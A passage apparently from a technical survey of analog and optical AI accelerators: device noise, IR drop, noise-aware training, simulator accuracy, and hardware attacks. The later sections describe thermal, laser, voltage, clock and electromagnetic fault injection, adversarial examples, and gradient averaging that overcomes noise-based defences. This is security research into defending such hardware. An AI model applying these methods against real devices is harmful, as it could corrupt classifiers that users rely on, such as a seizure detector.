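In *NeuroSim V1.5*, Read, Lee and colleagues (2025) used their simulator to compare device variation, stuck cells and drift in resistive memory (RRAM). Each cell stored one bit, so an 8-bit weight took eight cells. To model variation, they gave each conductance level its own mean and standard deviation. To model stuck cells, they fixed randomly chosen cells at the highest or lowest conductance level.

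How much variation a network tolerated depended on the network and the difficulty of its task. VGG8, which sorted small photographs into 10 categories, worked reasonably well until variation in the high-conductance state reached 20%. ResNet-18, with 100 categories, lost a lot of accuracy at 10%, and ResNet-50, with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, did so at 5%. The accuracy of Swin-T, a transformer also tested on ImageNet, dropped to 0% with variation of 2% in the high-conductance state and 4% in the low-conductance state.

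Stuck cells did the most harm. Even at the lowest rates tested, ResNet-50 lost accuracy and the two smaller networks were of limited use. This ranking depends on the ranges that Read and colleagues chose, because 5% variation and 1% stuck cells have no common scale. A single stuck cell can cause a large error. If the second cell of the example column sticks at 1 microsiemens instead of 20, the total falls from 8.5 to 4.7 microamps. In the simulated chips, a stuck cell may hold the highest bit of a weight, which is worth 128. If 1% of cells are stuck, about 8% of the 8-bit weights contain at least one stuck cell, although some of these cells will happen to hold the right bit.

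VGG8 kept the most accuracy when its cells drifted towards the highest conductance and the least when they drifted towards the lowest. Read and colleagues attribute this to the drift formula, which produces larger absolute changes in cells that start at high conductance.

Swin-T's weakness was traced to the size of its column sums. ResNet-50 sets all negative activations to zero, so many of its cells carry no current and add no error. Swin-T has fewer zero activations, so more cells contribute to each sum. Reading 8 rows at a time instead of 32 made Swin-T about as tolerant of variation as ResNet-50, but reduced its speed from 388 to 278 images a second.

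Read and colleagues also ran the networks with the output errors of four specific designs. The errors of one design, an RRAM chip, were measured on the chip, and those of the other three came from circuit simulations. The real chip had the widest spread of errors. The small networks lost about 2% more accuracy on it than on the other designs, and ResNet-50 kept a high accuracy on only two designs, both simulated. These results are a reason to be careful with circuit simulations, but they don't prove that the simulations are too optimistic, because the designs use different kinds of memory.

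### Converter precision

A converter with b bits has 2^b levels. A 4-bit converter that covers 0 to 16 microamps has levels 1 microamp apart, so it reads 8.5 microamps as 8 or 9. That error of 0.5 microamps is about as large as the effect of 10% noise in every cell. An 8-bit converter with the same range has levels 0.06 microamps apart. A designer can make the steps finer by narrowing the range, but the converter then clips any current above the range.

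Read and colleagues give a formula for the number of bits that would avoid any loss:

bits = log₂(R × (2^p − 1) × (2^c − 1)), rounded up

R is the number of rows, p is the number of bits in each input and c is the number of bits in each cell. An array with 128 rows, 1-bit inputs and 1-bit cells needs 7 bits. One with 512 rows, 8-bit inputs and 4-bit cells needs 21 bits, which would take far too much energy and chip area. Designers therefore accept some rounding and clipping. In the NeuroSim simulations, removing one bit reduced accuracy only slightly, and two could be removed from some designs.

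Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, show how much the outcome depends on the way a network is laid out on the chip. They simulated ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, on PCM arrays of 512 by 512 cells, one day after programming. On an ordinary digital processor, this network is right 84.5% of the time. The simulated analog chip gave these accuracies, with and without their correction method:

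| Converter | Uncorrected, no IR drop | Corrected, no IR drop | Uncorrected, double wire resistance | Corrected, double wire resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.0% | 80.2% | 3.7% | 79.8% |
| 6 bits | 44.1% | 82.2% | 45.2% | 82.3% |
| 8 bits | 44.4% | 82.5% | 44.5% | 82.7% |

The correction requires no retraining, and on a perfect chip it would leave the result unchanged. It subtracts the average input before the analog computation and adds its known contribution back digitally. It also makes the chip compute mixtures of the outputs, which a digital circuit then separates. For example, if two columns would produce 10 and 0, the chip instead computes (10 + 0)/√2 and (10 − 0)/√2, which are both about 7.07. The converter then has to cover values only up to 7.07 instead of 10, so its steps can be finer, and the gain is larger with hundreds of outputs.

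Mixing also helps with the weights. The largest weight in an array sets the scale for converting the others to conductances, so one very large weight confines the rest to a small part of the range, where a given error matters more. In ViT-B/16, mixing lowered the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one by a factor of 2.5. The whole method adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

Raising the converter's resolution from 6 to 8 bits improved the uncorrected network by only 0.3 points, because beyond about 6 bits, errors in the cells dominate and a better converter mostly measures the noise more precisely. Karfakis and Gupta calculate that a PCM weight is as precise as a 4.6-bit number one second after programming and a 4.3-bit number after a day.

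Over five simulated days without reprogramming the chips, the corrected vision networks lost at most 1.7 points. ResNet-50 fell to 7.2% on PCM when its batch normalization was recalibrated only once, at the start, so that remedy works only if it is repeated.

### Does IR drop matter?

In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, doubling the wire resistance had almost no effect. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) likewise treats programming noise and converter noise as the dominant errors. But Luquin and colleagues call IR drop, the voltage lost across wire resistance, the most significant circuit error.

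The size of the drop depends on the array, the wires and the current. All the current in a column flows towards the converter, so the last segment of wire carries the whole total. If n cells each pass a current I, and each segment has a resistance r, the voltage lost at the far end is

V_lost = r × I × n(n + 1)/2

With 1 ohm per segment, the four-cell column loses about 20 microvolts, which is negligible. At the same average current of 2.1 microamps per cell, a column of 64 cells would lose 4.4 millivolts and a column of 512 would lose 280 millivolts, which is more than the input voltages of 100 and 200 millivolts. The actual loss in the larger column would be smaller, because a lower voltage also reduces the currents, but an array with columns this long would still be useless.

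*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) also derives an error that grows with array size. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) reports simulations of crossbars that split signals into frequencies rather than run neural networks. Increasing the array size from 64 to 1,024 lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 20 decibels, so errors grew more than tenfold relative to the signal.

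Array size doesn't explain the disagreement, however, because Luquin and colleagues also simulated columns of 512 cells and found errors about as small as Karfakis and Gupta's. In Luquin and colleagues' model of a 14-nanometre circuit, IR drop alone caused an error of 2.3%, relative to the spread of the outputs. Karfakis and Gupta found about 4% in the worst layer, on a slightly different measure.

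The studies compare IR drop with different errors. An error of 4% hardly matters next to the steps of a 4-bit converter, which are about half the size of a typical output. Luquin and colleagues compared IR drop with other circuit errors, which were even smaller, and found that read noise was about as harmful. They then raised the wire resistance to as much as ten times its normal value, while Karfakis and Gupta stopped at twice. As the resistance rose, the accuracy of two language models on a yes-or-no task fell towards 50%, the result expected from random guessing.

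Both teams also assumed small currents. Karfakis and Gupta's cells have a conductance of at most 25 microsiemens. In Luquin and colleagues' design, positive and negative currents cancel inside the column, which keeps the total below 100 microamps. The RRAM cells in the NeuroSim study reach 333 microsiemens, so at the same voltage they could pass 13 times as much current as Karfakis and Gupta's cells and lose up to 13 times as much voltage in the wires. Karfakis and Gupta tested IR drop only on PCM, so their reassuring result may not apply to these RRAM cells. In the Fourier simulations, RRAM lost 5 decibels to IR drop even in the smallest arrays, while a second type of memory performed much better.

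*State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a far more sensitive circuit. With one method of sensing the current, a simulated classifier's accuracy fell from 93% with almost no wire resistance to 60% with 0.1 ohms per segment. With a second method, it fell from 90% to 73%. At 1 ohm per segment, accuracy was 27% with both methods. The test had only 30 images, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points, but a fall from 93% to 27% is too large to be chance. With the second method, the voltage dropped by 22.7 millivolts along a row at 0.1 ohms per segment. Even if the row had 500 segments, that drop would require a current of about 0.45 milliamps, over four times the maximum in Luquin and colleagues' column.

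Because IR drop is predictable, engineers can partly correct it. Luquin and colleagues ran sample inputs through the simulated chip, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and calculated one scale factor and one offset for each column. Applying these corrections made both language models much more resistant to IR drop, but it removes only the average loss and leaves the part that changes from input to input.

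### Noise-aware training

Engineers can also prepare a network for a noisy chip by training it with noise. Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training*, write the method out as an algorithm, which in outline goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Convert the current weights into pairs of conductances, add random errors from a model of the chip, and convert the results back into noisy weights.
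3. Run the examples through the network with the noisy weights and measure how wrong the answers are.
4. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the error.
5. Use the gradient to adjust the clean weights, throw the noisy ones away, and start again with new examples and new noise.

Over many rounds, training produces weights that give good answers on average across the noise. A network that depends on one weight being exactly right performs badly when noise is added, so training adjusts the weights to reduce that dependence.

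Fang and Wang tested the method on a simulated chip with several imperfections at once. Without noise-aware training, an image classifier on this chip reached only 35.8% accuracy. They then varied one imperfection at a time. Noise-aware training restored nearly the full accuracy under read noise, device variation, drift and a simplified form of IR drop, even when these errors were large. It also compensated for moderate numbers of stuck cells, as long as enough working cells remained.

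Training failed with a detailed model of IR drop, in which the error depends on all the weights and inputs together, because the gradients varied too much from batch to batch for it to converge. It also failed with converter rounding. A converter's output jumps between fixed levels, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding in step 3 but calculates the gradient as if the output changed linearly with the input.

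*Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technique to hardware noise. It computes the network's outputs with a realistic, complicated noise model but leaves the noise out when calculating the gradient. Compared with ordinary noise-aware training, this improved image classification accuracy by up to 5.3% and made training 2.2 times as fast. The failures that Fang and Wang saw may therefore be due as much to the basic training method as to the errors themselves, and Fang and Wang limit their conclusions to that method.

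Luquin and colleagues trained their language models with Gaussian noise. This made the models robust to read noise and converter rounding, but not to IR drop (the voltage lost to wire resistance), which doesn't behave like random noise.

Noise-aware training works best when the noise in training matches the noise on the chip. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, trained a small image classifier with noise of one fixed strength and tested it with other strengths. Accuracy was highest at the training strength and declined as the test strength moved away from it. This matters because noise on real chips changes with temperature, supply voltage and age, and differs between chips of the same design.

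Wang and colleagues vary the noise level during training. Each time, the computer draws a level at random from a bell curve around the expected level, then draws the noise itself. To measure robustness, they plotted each method's accuracy against noise level and divided the area under the curve by the area under an ideal curve, which they built from networks trained at exactly the noise level of the test. They report that varying the noise level raised this measure from 72.3% to 97.3% on small photographs in 10 categories, and from 38.5% to 89.9% on a harder set.

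These tests used only simulated noise, although *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which covers the same method, cites observations on real analog hardware as motivation. The tests also varied only the strength of the noise, so they don't show how well the method works when errors stay the same from one inference to the next, as with the fixed patterns that *RACE-AIMC* simulates.

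Training with noise isn't always worthwhile. In Tegin and colleagues' system, several sensors send their results to a central computer by radio. Noise-aware training hardly improved the system, perhaps because radio noise outweighed the noise of the memory cells, so they trained without it. For large models, noise-aware training also takes a lot of computation, and Karfakis and Gupta's correction achieves nearly the same accuracy without any such training. On simulated PCM, ResNet-50 reached 61.3% accuracy with neither method, 73.7% with their correction and 74.7% with noise-aware training.

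### How far to trust the simulators

A simulator that solves the equations of every wire and cell is too slow for a large network. Read and colleagues timed three simulators running ResNet-50 on one image with device noise. With 8-bit inputs and cells, CrossSim, which models the physics in most detail, took 9.8 seconds, NeuroSim took 0.0085 seconds, and IBM's AIHWKit took 0.003 seconds. With 1-bit inputs and cells, which require many more steps, CrossSim took 1,220 seconds and NeuroSim took 0.24 seconds. At 1,220 seconds per image, the standard ImageNet test of 50,000 images would take almost two years.

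The fast programs omit some effects. NeuroSim can sample errors from measured statistics, but it doesn't calculate IR drop for each input, and its developers list such effects as future work. Luquin and colleagues added a simplified IR drop model to AIHWKit. It gave a total error of 2.51%, compared with 2.54% in their detailed circuit simulation, but made the program about ten times slower.

*MemIntelli* (2025) describes another simulator, whose wire model gave results identical to those of the circuit simulator LTspice on an array of 64 by 64 cells. A check like this shows that the fast program solves its equations correctly, but only measurements on a real chip can show whether the equations describe that chip.

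## Deliberate attacks on analog and optical accelerators

A memory cell conducts differently when it is hot, a neuron circuit fires at a different point when its supply voltage changes, and light travels through silicon at a different speed when the silicon warms. These effects cause small errors in any analog chip. An attacker who controls the heat, the voltage or a laser beam can make the errors much larger and partly choose where they occur. Nearly all the evidence for such attacks comes from simulations. Researchers have measured only one of the four attacks described here on a real chip. It was an optical attack, and they measured it on a single switch.

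### Heat from another user's workload

Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, consider a resistive-memory accelerator that several customers share. Each customer has separate tiles, which are blocks of 96 crossbars, and can't read or change anyone else's weights. But heat spreads between tiles. A cell with conductance G at voltage V gives off V²G watts of heat, so a customer whose model uses high voltages and high conductances warms the neighbouring tiles.

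In these cells, heat lowers the high-conductance state and hardly affects the low one. The simulation uses the formula

G_on(T) = (20 − 0.1 × (T − 300)) × G_off

where T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K (27°C), the high state conducts 20 times as well as the low one. At 330 K it conducts only 17 times as well, a loss of 15%. The column currents shrink, the converters output the wrong levels, and each layer passes its errors to the next. Rescaling the outputs, which corrects uniform drift, would help only partly, because the tiles nearest the attacker get hottest.

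Bommana and colleagues calculated the temperatures with a thermal simulator, then simulated three networks that sort small photographs into 10 categories. In the worst case, the attacker held 80% of the tiles and ran a model designed to draw as much power as possible:

| Network | Attacker's tiles | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 164 | 93.1% | 54.6% |
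| DenseNet40 | 272 | 86.9% | 17.8% |
| VGG8 | 56 | 85.9% | 81.6% |

VGG8 is a smaller network than the other two, so its simulated chip was smaller and the attacker had fewer tiles to produce heat with. Its tiles warmed by about 15 K, compared with more than 30 K for the others, so VGG8 isn't necessarily more robust.

The damage became serious once the attacker controlled about half of the tiles. Sending extreme inputs to an ordinary network caused no measurable heating, because the later layers' inputs depend on the network's weights. Stacking two chips increased the damage to a victim on the chip farther from the heat sink, where even normal operation lowered ResNet18's accuracy by about 3%.

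The researchers checked the temperature formula against measurements of 100 cells on a real crossbar. Between 300 and 400 K, the ratio of high to low conductance fell by 40%, which they consider close to the 50% in their simulation. But the high conductance in the real cells fell by only 21%, from 190 to 150 nanosiemens, and the low one rose from 15 to 20. The simulation halves the high conductance and keeps the low one fixed. The difference between the two states, which distinguishes one stored value from another, therefore shrinks by 26% in the real cells and by 53% in the simulation. The simulated accuracy losses are probably too large for a chip like the one they measured.

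### Laser-induced current in memory cells

Light that hits silicon frees electrons, which can flow as an unwanted current. In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) simulated the effect of such a current on a crossbar of 256 by 128 memristors, cells whose resistance depends on the currents that have passed through them. They added currents to individual cells, without simulating the light itself, and calculated how the column currents changed.

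A weak injected current adds an error to the column's sum while the laser is on. The share of the current that reaches the end of the column depends on the cell's resistance. It was about 23% for a 5,000-ohm cell and 7% for a 20,000-ohm cell. An attacker who can read the column currents can therefore estimate the resistance, and with it the stored weight. The best estimate for a 17,000-ohm cell was off by 0.35%. The paper's figure of "up to 99.7% accuracy" is for these weight estimates, not for a neural network's answers.

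A much stronger current changes the weight itself. In a simulation of one memristor, it permanently raised the resistance from 138 to 336 ohms, which cut the conductance by 59%. If the second cell of the example column lost the same share of its conductance, the column's total would drop from 8.5 to 6.1 microamps and stay there after the attack.

Rahman and Burleson didn't run a neural network, so how much accuracy one would lose is unknown. The memristor whose weight changed also had a far lower resistance than the cells in their crossbar, so the result may not apply to those cells. They point out that a real laser spot would cover several neighbouring cells, whereas they simulated injecting current into one cell at a time.

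### Supply voltage and spiking neurons

In a spiking neural network, neurons exchange brief pulses, called spikes, instead of numbers. An analog neuron collects the charge from incoming spikes on a capacitor. When the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike of its own and resets. With a capacitance C, a threshold V_th and an average input current I, this takes a time of about

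t = C × V_th / I

In many circuits, both the threshold V_th and the input current I depend on the supply voltage. Nagarajan, Li and colleagues simulated two common neuron circuits in *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (2022). When they lowered the supply voltage by 20%, the threshold fell by about 18% in both, so the neurons fired earlier. The circuit that produces the input spikes delivered 32% less current, which on its own made the neurons fire later.

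The researchers then put changes of this kind into a simulated network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 100 excitatory neurons, which respond to the image, and 100 inhibitory ones. Each excitatory neuron activates one inhibitory neuron, which suppresses all the other excitatory neurons. Without an attack, the network was right 75.9% of the time. The worst losses were:

| What the attack changes | Reported loss of accuracy |
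|---|---|
| Strength of the input spikes | 1.5% |
| Threshold of the excitatory neurons | 7.3% |
| Threshold of the inhibitory neurons | 84.5% |
| Threshold of all neurons | 85.7% |
| Supply of the whole system | 84.9% |

These losses must be relative, because a network with 75.9% accuracy can't lose 85.7 percentage points. A relative loss of 85.7% leaves an accuracy of about 11%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The inhibitory neurons probably matter so much because they silence the neurons that should recognize the digit when they fire too easily. The small loss from weaker input spikes may be an underestimate, since the worst case reported is a 20% change and the circuit simulation had produced 32%.

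Nagarajan and colleagues describe their attacks as corrupting "critical training parameters", and they seem to have disturbed the network while it was learning. If so, the results don't show how a voltage change would affect an already trained network. The weakness is also fairly easy to remove. A reference circuit that keeps the threshold almost constant would reduce the loss to about zero, although it would add 65% to the area of a design with only 200 neurons.

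### Heating an optical circuit

Many optical accelerators multiply with Mach–Zehnder interferometers. An interferometer splits light into two paths, delays one of them slightly and brings the two together again. The delay, or phase shift φ, determines how much light leaves through each of two outputs. In the simplest arrangement, the shares are

P₁ = cos²(φ/2) and P₂ = sin²(φ/2)

All the light leaves through output 1 when there is no delay, and through output 2 when the delay is half a wavelength (φ = π). The accelerator stores a table of weights as the phase shifts of a mesh of interferometers. Light from many inputs passes through each interferometer, so one wrong phase shift can change many weights at once.

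Designers often put tiny heaters next to the light paths to adjust the light's phase. In *SecONN*, Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024) used such a heater on a real chip to imitate an attack. It completely reversed an optical switch, so light that should have left through one output left through the other. They argue that an attacker could heat the same spot with a laser, but they didn't test that in this measurement.

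They then simulated an optical network that recognizes handwritten digits and gave one phase shifter an error of π. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.8% on average when the faulty phase shifter was chosen at random, and to 2.5% in the worst case. Guessing would give about 10%, so the worst fault pushed the network towards wrong digits rather than making its answers random. The average is a better guide to what an attacker could do without knowing the chip's weak points.

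A single fault can matter so much partly because the simulated accelerator has only one small multiplier, built for 16-by-16 weight matrices, and uses it 945 times per image. A phase shifter that stayed hot throughout would distort all 945 multiplications.

Heating the whole chip may do less damage than heating one well-chosen spot. *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators under Hardware Security Attacks* (De Magalhaes, Nikdast and Nicolescu, 2023) cites a study in which raising the temperature from 25°C to 50°C reduced accuracy by 5%. An ordinary temperature sensor would detect such a rise, but Nishida and colleagues point out that it could easily miss a single hot spot.

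### Does analog noise protect against adversarial examples?

Some researchers argue that the imperfections of analog chips also improve security. To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually needs to know how small changes in the input affect the network's output. An imperfect chip computes a slightly different function from the network the attacker has studied, so the altered input may not cause an error on the chip.

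A simple attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes an image x as follows:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower J. The attacker changes every pixel's brightness by the small amount ε in the direction that raises J. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in several smaller steps and is usually more effective.

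Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, used simulated crossbars to test whether hardware imperfections protect a network from adversarial attacks. The attacker knew the network but not the hardware. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, the imperfections raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points on small photographs in 10 categories, 23 points with 100 categories and 10 points on ImageNet.

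*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports gains of more than 10 to 20% for another simulated network, VGG16. The crossbar's imperfections protected the network about 4% better than a rival defence called QUANOS against FGSM attacks, but QUANOS did better by 18 to 22% against PGD attacks.

Joksas and colleagues simulated crossbars with stuck cells and found that training a network with randomly stuck cells made it more accurate under attack. The training helped even when the designer misjudged the number of stuck cells. On a chip with 10% of its cells stuck, training with 20% stuck worked better than training with 10%.

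The best evidence comes from *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024), which used a real IBM chip with phase-change memory to sort small photographs into 10 categories. The original network classified 88.4% of images correctly in software, and the version retrained for the chip classified 84.3% correctly on it. Besides PGD, the study used two attacks that don't need gradients: Square, which tries random changes to square patches of the image, and OnePixel, which changes only a tiny part of it. The study counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so the chip's ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

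In software, one fairly mild PGD attack fooled the network on 85% of these images, and a OnePixel attack fooled it on 65%. All three attacks succeeded less often on the chip than in software or on a simulated digital accelerator. But this comparison favours the chip, because the researchers designed the attacks on it using a simulated copy, whereas they designed the other attacks using the target systems themselves.

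Lammie and colleagues also used the simulated copy to find which errors protect the network. When both reduced ordinary accuracy by the same amount, noise added to a crossbar's output protected the network better than noise in the weights. As the simulated cells drifted over a week, accuracy without an attack fell from 87.1% to 80.9%, while resistance to attacks tended to increase. The protection therefore comes with some loss of ordinary accuracy, and the researchers expect the protection to shrink as chips become more precise.

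Evidence for optical chips is scarcer. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes the imperfections of optical accelerators as a "built-in defender against adversarial attacks", but the attacks are bit flips in the stored weights. Some optical chips represent a weight by the number of equal segments they switch on. If the memory stores the weight in the same way, flipping any one bit changes the weight by only one step. With this and a second method that repairs damaged weights, simulated networks kept almost their full accuracy after 100 bit flips, using less than 3% more memory. These results don't show whether optical noise protects against altered images.

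### Attacks that allow for the noise

A defence can seem to work because it prevents the attacker from finding harmful changes, even though such changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke several published defences of this kind by adapting the attack to each one. In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) argue that crossbar imperfections protect a network, and they attribute the protection to gradient obfuscation, so the same objection applies directly to analog chips.

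If the noise changes from run to run, the attacker can average it out. Instead of calculating the gradient once, the attacker calculates it k times for the same image, each time with different noise nᵢ, and uses the mean:

g = (1/k) × Σ ∇ₓJ(x, nᵢ)

Averaging the gradient over k runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of k. If the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. The mean of 100 runs has a standard deviation of 0.05 and gives the right sign 98% of the time. Since FGSM uses only the sign, the attack would work almost as well as it would without noise, but it would need 100 times as many runs.

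Averaging doesn't remove fixed errors such as stuck cells. To account for them, the attacker has to measure or model the particular chip and design the images for it. Roy and colleagues tried this with simulated crossbars, and attacks designed on a matching model of the hardware overcame the protection. *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* also includes attacks designed on a model of the crossbar. Joksas and colleagues assumed an attacker who believes the chip is perfect, so they tested their training only against attacks that weren't adapted to the hardware.

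None of these studies appears to have averaged gradients over repeated runs. Lammie and colleagues came closest, in an experiment that gave the attacker full access to the IBM chip. The attacker estimated the chip's actual weights from many test multiplications, recorded the values that passed between the layers, and calculated the gradient on a digital copy. On a sample of 1,000 images, these attacks succeeded more often than those designed on the simulated chip, but less often than attacks on the digital accelerator.

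Estimating the weights from many multiplications averages out some of their noise. But the other values used to compute each gradient seem to have come from single, noisy runs, so an attacker who averaged repeated runs might do better. Lammie and colleagues correctly argue that gradient masking can't explain the results for Square and OnePixel, which don't use gradients. Noise can still mislead these attacks, because they keep changes that seem to help, and a random fluctuation can make a useless change look helpful. Repeating each trial and averaging the results would reduce this problem as well.

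Their simulations also suggest that averaging wouldn't remove all of the protection. Errors that stayed the same protected the network about as well as errors that changed from run to run. An attacker with enough access can measure fixed errors, but has to do so separately for each chip. Analog noise may therefore be more useful against someone who wants to fool thousands of devices with the same image than against someone who has one particular device and plenty of time.

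## Voltage, clock, electromagnetic and laser faults in digital processors

A digital chip is unaffected by most of the small errors that build up in an analog one. But each step of a digital computation has to finish by a deadline, and a disturbance that makes the chip miss the deadline can produce a completely wrong number.

### Missing the clock edge

At each tick of the clock, registers (small stores for a few bits) release their values into the logic, and at the next tick other registers store the results. Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, give the condition for this to work, which is roughly

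t_clock ≥ t_register + t_logic + t_setup

Here t_clock is the time between clock ticks, t_register is the time a register takes to output its value, t_logic is the delay along the slowest path through the logic, and t_setup is how long the result must hold steady before the next tick. The full condition also allows for ticks that reach some registers later than others.

Suppose the three delays are 0.10, 0.75 and 0.05 nanoseconds. They add up to 0.90, which fits within a clock period of 1 nanosecond. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a dip in the supply might slow the logic by 20%. The logic then takes 0.90 nanoseconds instead of 0.75, and the total rises to 1.05. The tick comes too early, and the register stores whatever is on its wires at that moment. Shortening one clock period to 0.85 nanoseconds would have the same effect at the normal voltage.

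The error can be large. In the earlier digital multiplication, the chip added 10, 40, 5 and 30, ending with 55 + 30 = 85, or 01010101 in binary. In a simple adder, carries pass from right to left as they do on paper, so the bits with the highest place values are ready last. If the final carry arrives too late, the register stores 00010101, which is 21 instead of 85.

### Four ways to cause a fault

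Attackers and testers use four main methods:

| Method | What it disturbs | Precision | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | The speed of all logic on the same power supply | Good in time, poor in space | The power wiring, or a circuit that shares it |
| Clock glitch | The length of a clock period | Down to single steps, poor in space | The clock signal |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Currents in the wiring beneath a small coil | One region of the chip | Very close to the chip, often with the device's case removed |
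| Laser | Transistors under the light spot | Down to single bits | An opened chip package |

According to *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks* (Tajik and Ganji, 2020), voltage, clock and electromagnetic attacks mostly cause timing faults, while a laser can also flip chosen bits in memory. Electromagnetic pulses are less predictable, however. They can also flip stored bits or disturb the circuits that control the chip, and researchers often can't tell which happened.

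### Wrong numbers and skipped instructions

In a fixed-circuit accelerator, a fault usually changes a number. A microcontroller, a small processor that runs a program one instruction at a time, can also fail by skipping an instruction. It then processes its numbers incorrectly, even if the numbers themselves are all correct.

Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, traced corrupted values through a small handwritten-digit recognition network running on the stick, a USB accelerator. In one type of fault, a few values in a late layer jumped from between −3 and −1 to more than 2,000. The error passed through the following layers and made the score for the digit 2 enormous. The network had given the digit 5 a probability of 98%, but it now gave the digit 2 a probability of 100%.

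Errors in early layers often disappear. Another fault slightly changed about 300 values in the first layer, but the answer stayed the same. Ordoñez and Yang (2024) explain in *Derailed* that the layers in between remove many errors because they set negative values to zero and discard part of the data. No layer follows the last one to remove its errors, so a fault there directly affects the scores.

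A skipped instruction can be just as damaging. Many networks end with a function called softmax, which turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 5 and 1 into probabilities of about 5%, 94% and 2%, so the second class wins. A microcontroller sums the exponentials in a loop, one class at a time. If a fault makes it leave the loop after the first class, the sum contains only e², the first class gets e²/e² = 100%, and the others stay at zero. The processor then assigns every input to the first class. Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino did this with a clock glitch in 2022, according to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026). If the first class of a seizure detector were "no seizure", the same fault would prevent it from raising an alarm.

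### Clock and electromagnetic faults on FPGA accelerators

Ordoñez and Yang disturbed the clock of an accelerator on an FPGA (a rewirable chip) while it ran three networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The accelerator computes the final scores in order, up to 16 categories at a time, so the timing of the disturbance determined which scores went wrong. Some of these scores rose sharply, and the network assigned the photograph to one of those categories. ResNet50 placed 93% of the photographs in the range of categories that the researchers had chosen, MobileNetV2 92% and InceptionV1 81%.

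Ordoñez and Yang's attack needed no knowledge of the weights and used very short glitches. An earlier clock attack that they cite had to disturb 10% of the computation to cause 98% misclassification, and it couldn't steer the result. But Ordoñez and Yang's setup made their attack easier, because the glitch circuit was on the same FPGA as the accelerator, controlled its clock and received a signal whenever it began a new photograph. Their attack could steer the result only towards a group of neighbouring categories, not a single one.

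Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, attacked the last step, in which the chip compares the scores and picks the highest. A single clock glitch made the chip skip a chosen class in 80% to 87% of attempts. They report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These accuracy figures probably apply only to images of the class under attack, since the glitch did not change the scores of the other classes and caused no other misclassifications.

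Electromagnetic pulses can also corrupt the stored weights of a network on an FPGA. In a 2025 study by Goswami and colleagues, cited by Hommes and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by up to 40% when the pulses hit the weights of sensitive layers. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) found in *The Weight of a Bit* that integer weights withstand a single electromagnetic fault better than floating-point weights.

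### The Neural Compute Stick

Bhasin and colleagues repeated their electromagnetic injections 100 times, and 21% caused a misclassification, 32% caused a system error and 47% had no useful effect. The 21% is the success rate under conditions the researchers had already found by making about 10 million injections, not the chance that a random pulse succeeds. Most of the faults in that search were plain failures, such as a model that wouldn't load. The researchers also fired bursts of pulses because they couldn't time a single pulse precisely.

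Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, used single pulses and much larger networks. They aimed at a sensitive spot on the chip and ran 256 trials for each row of this table, with 512 ImageNet photographs per trial:

| Network | Time of the pulse | No change | Small change in accuracy | Lasting collapse | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
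| ResNet-18 | While classifying | 57% | under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | While classifying | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | While classifying | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | While idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

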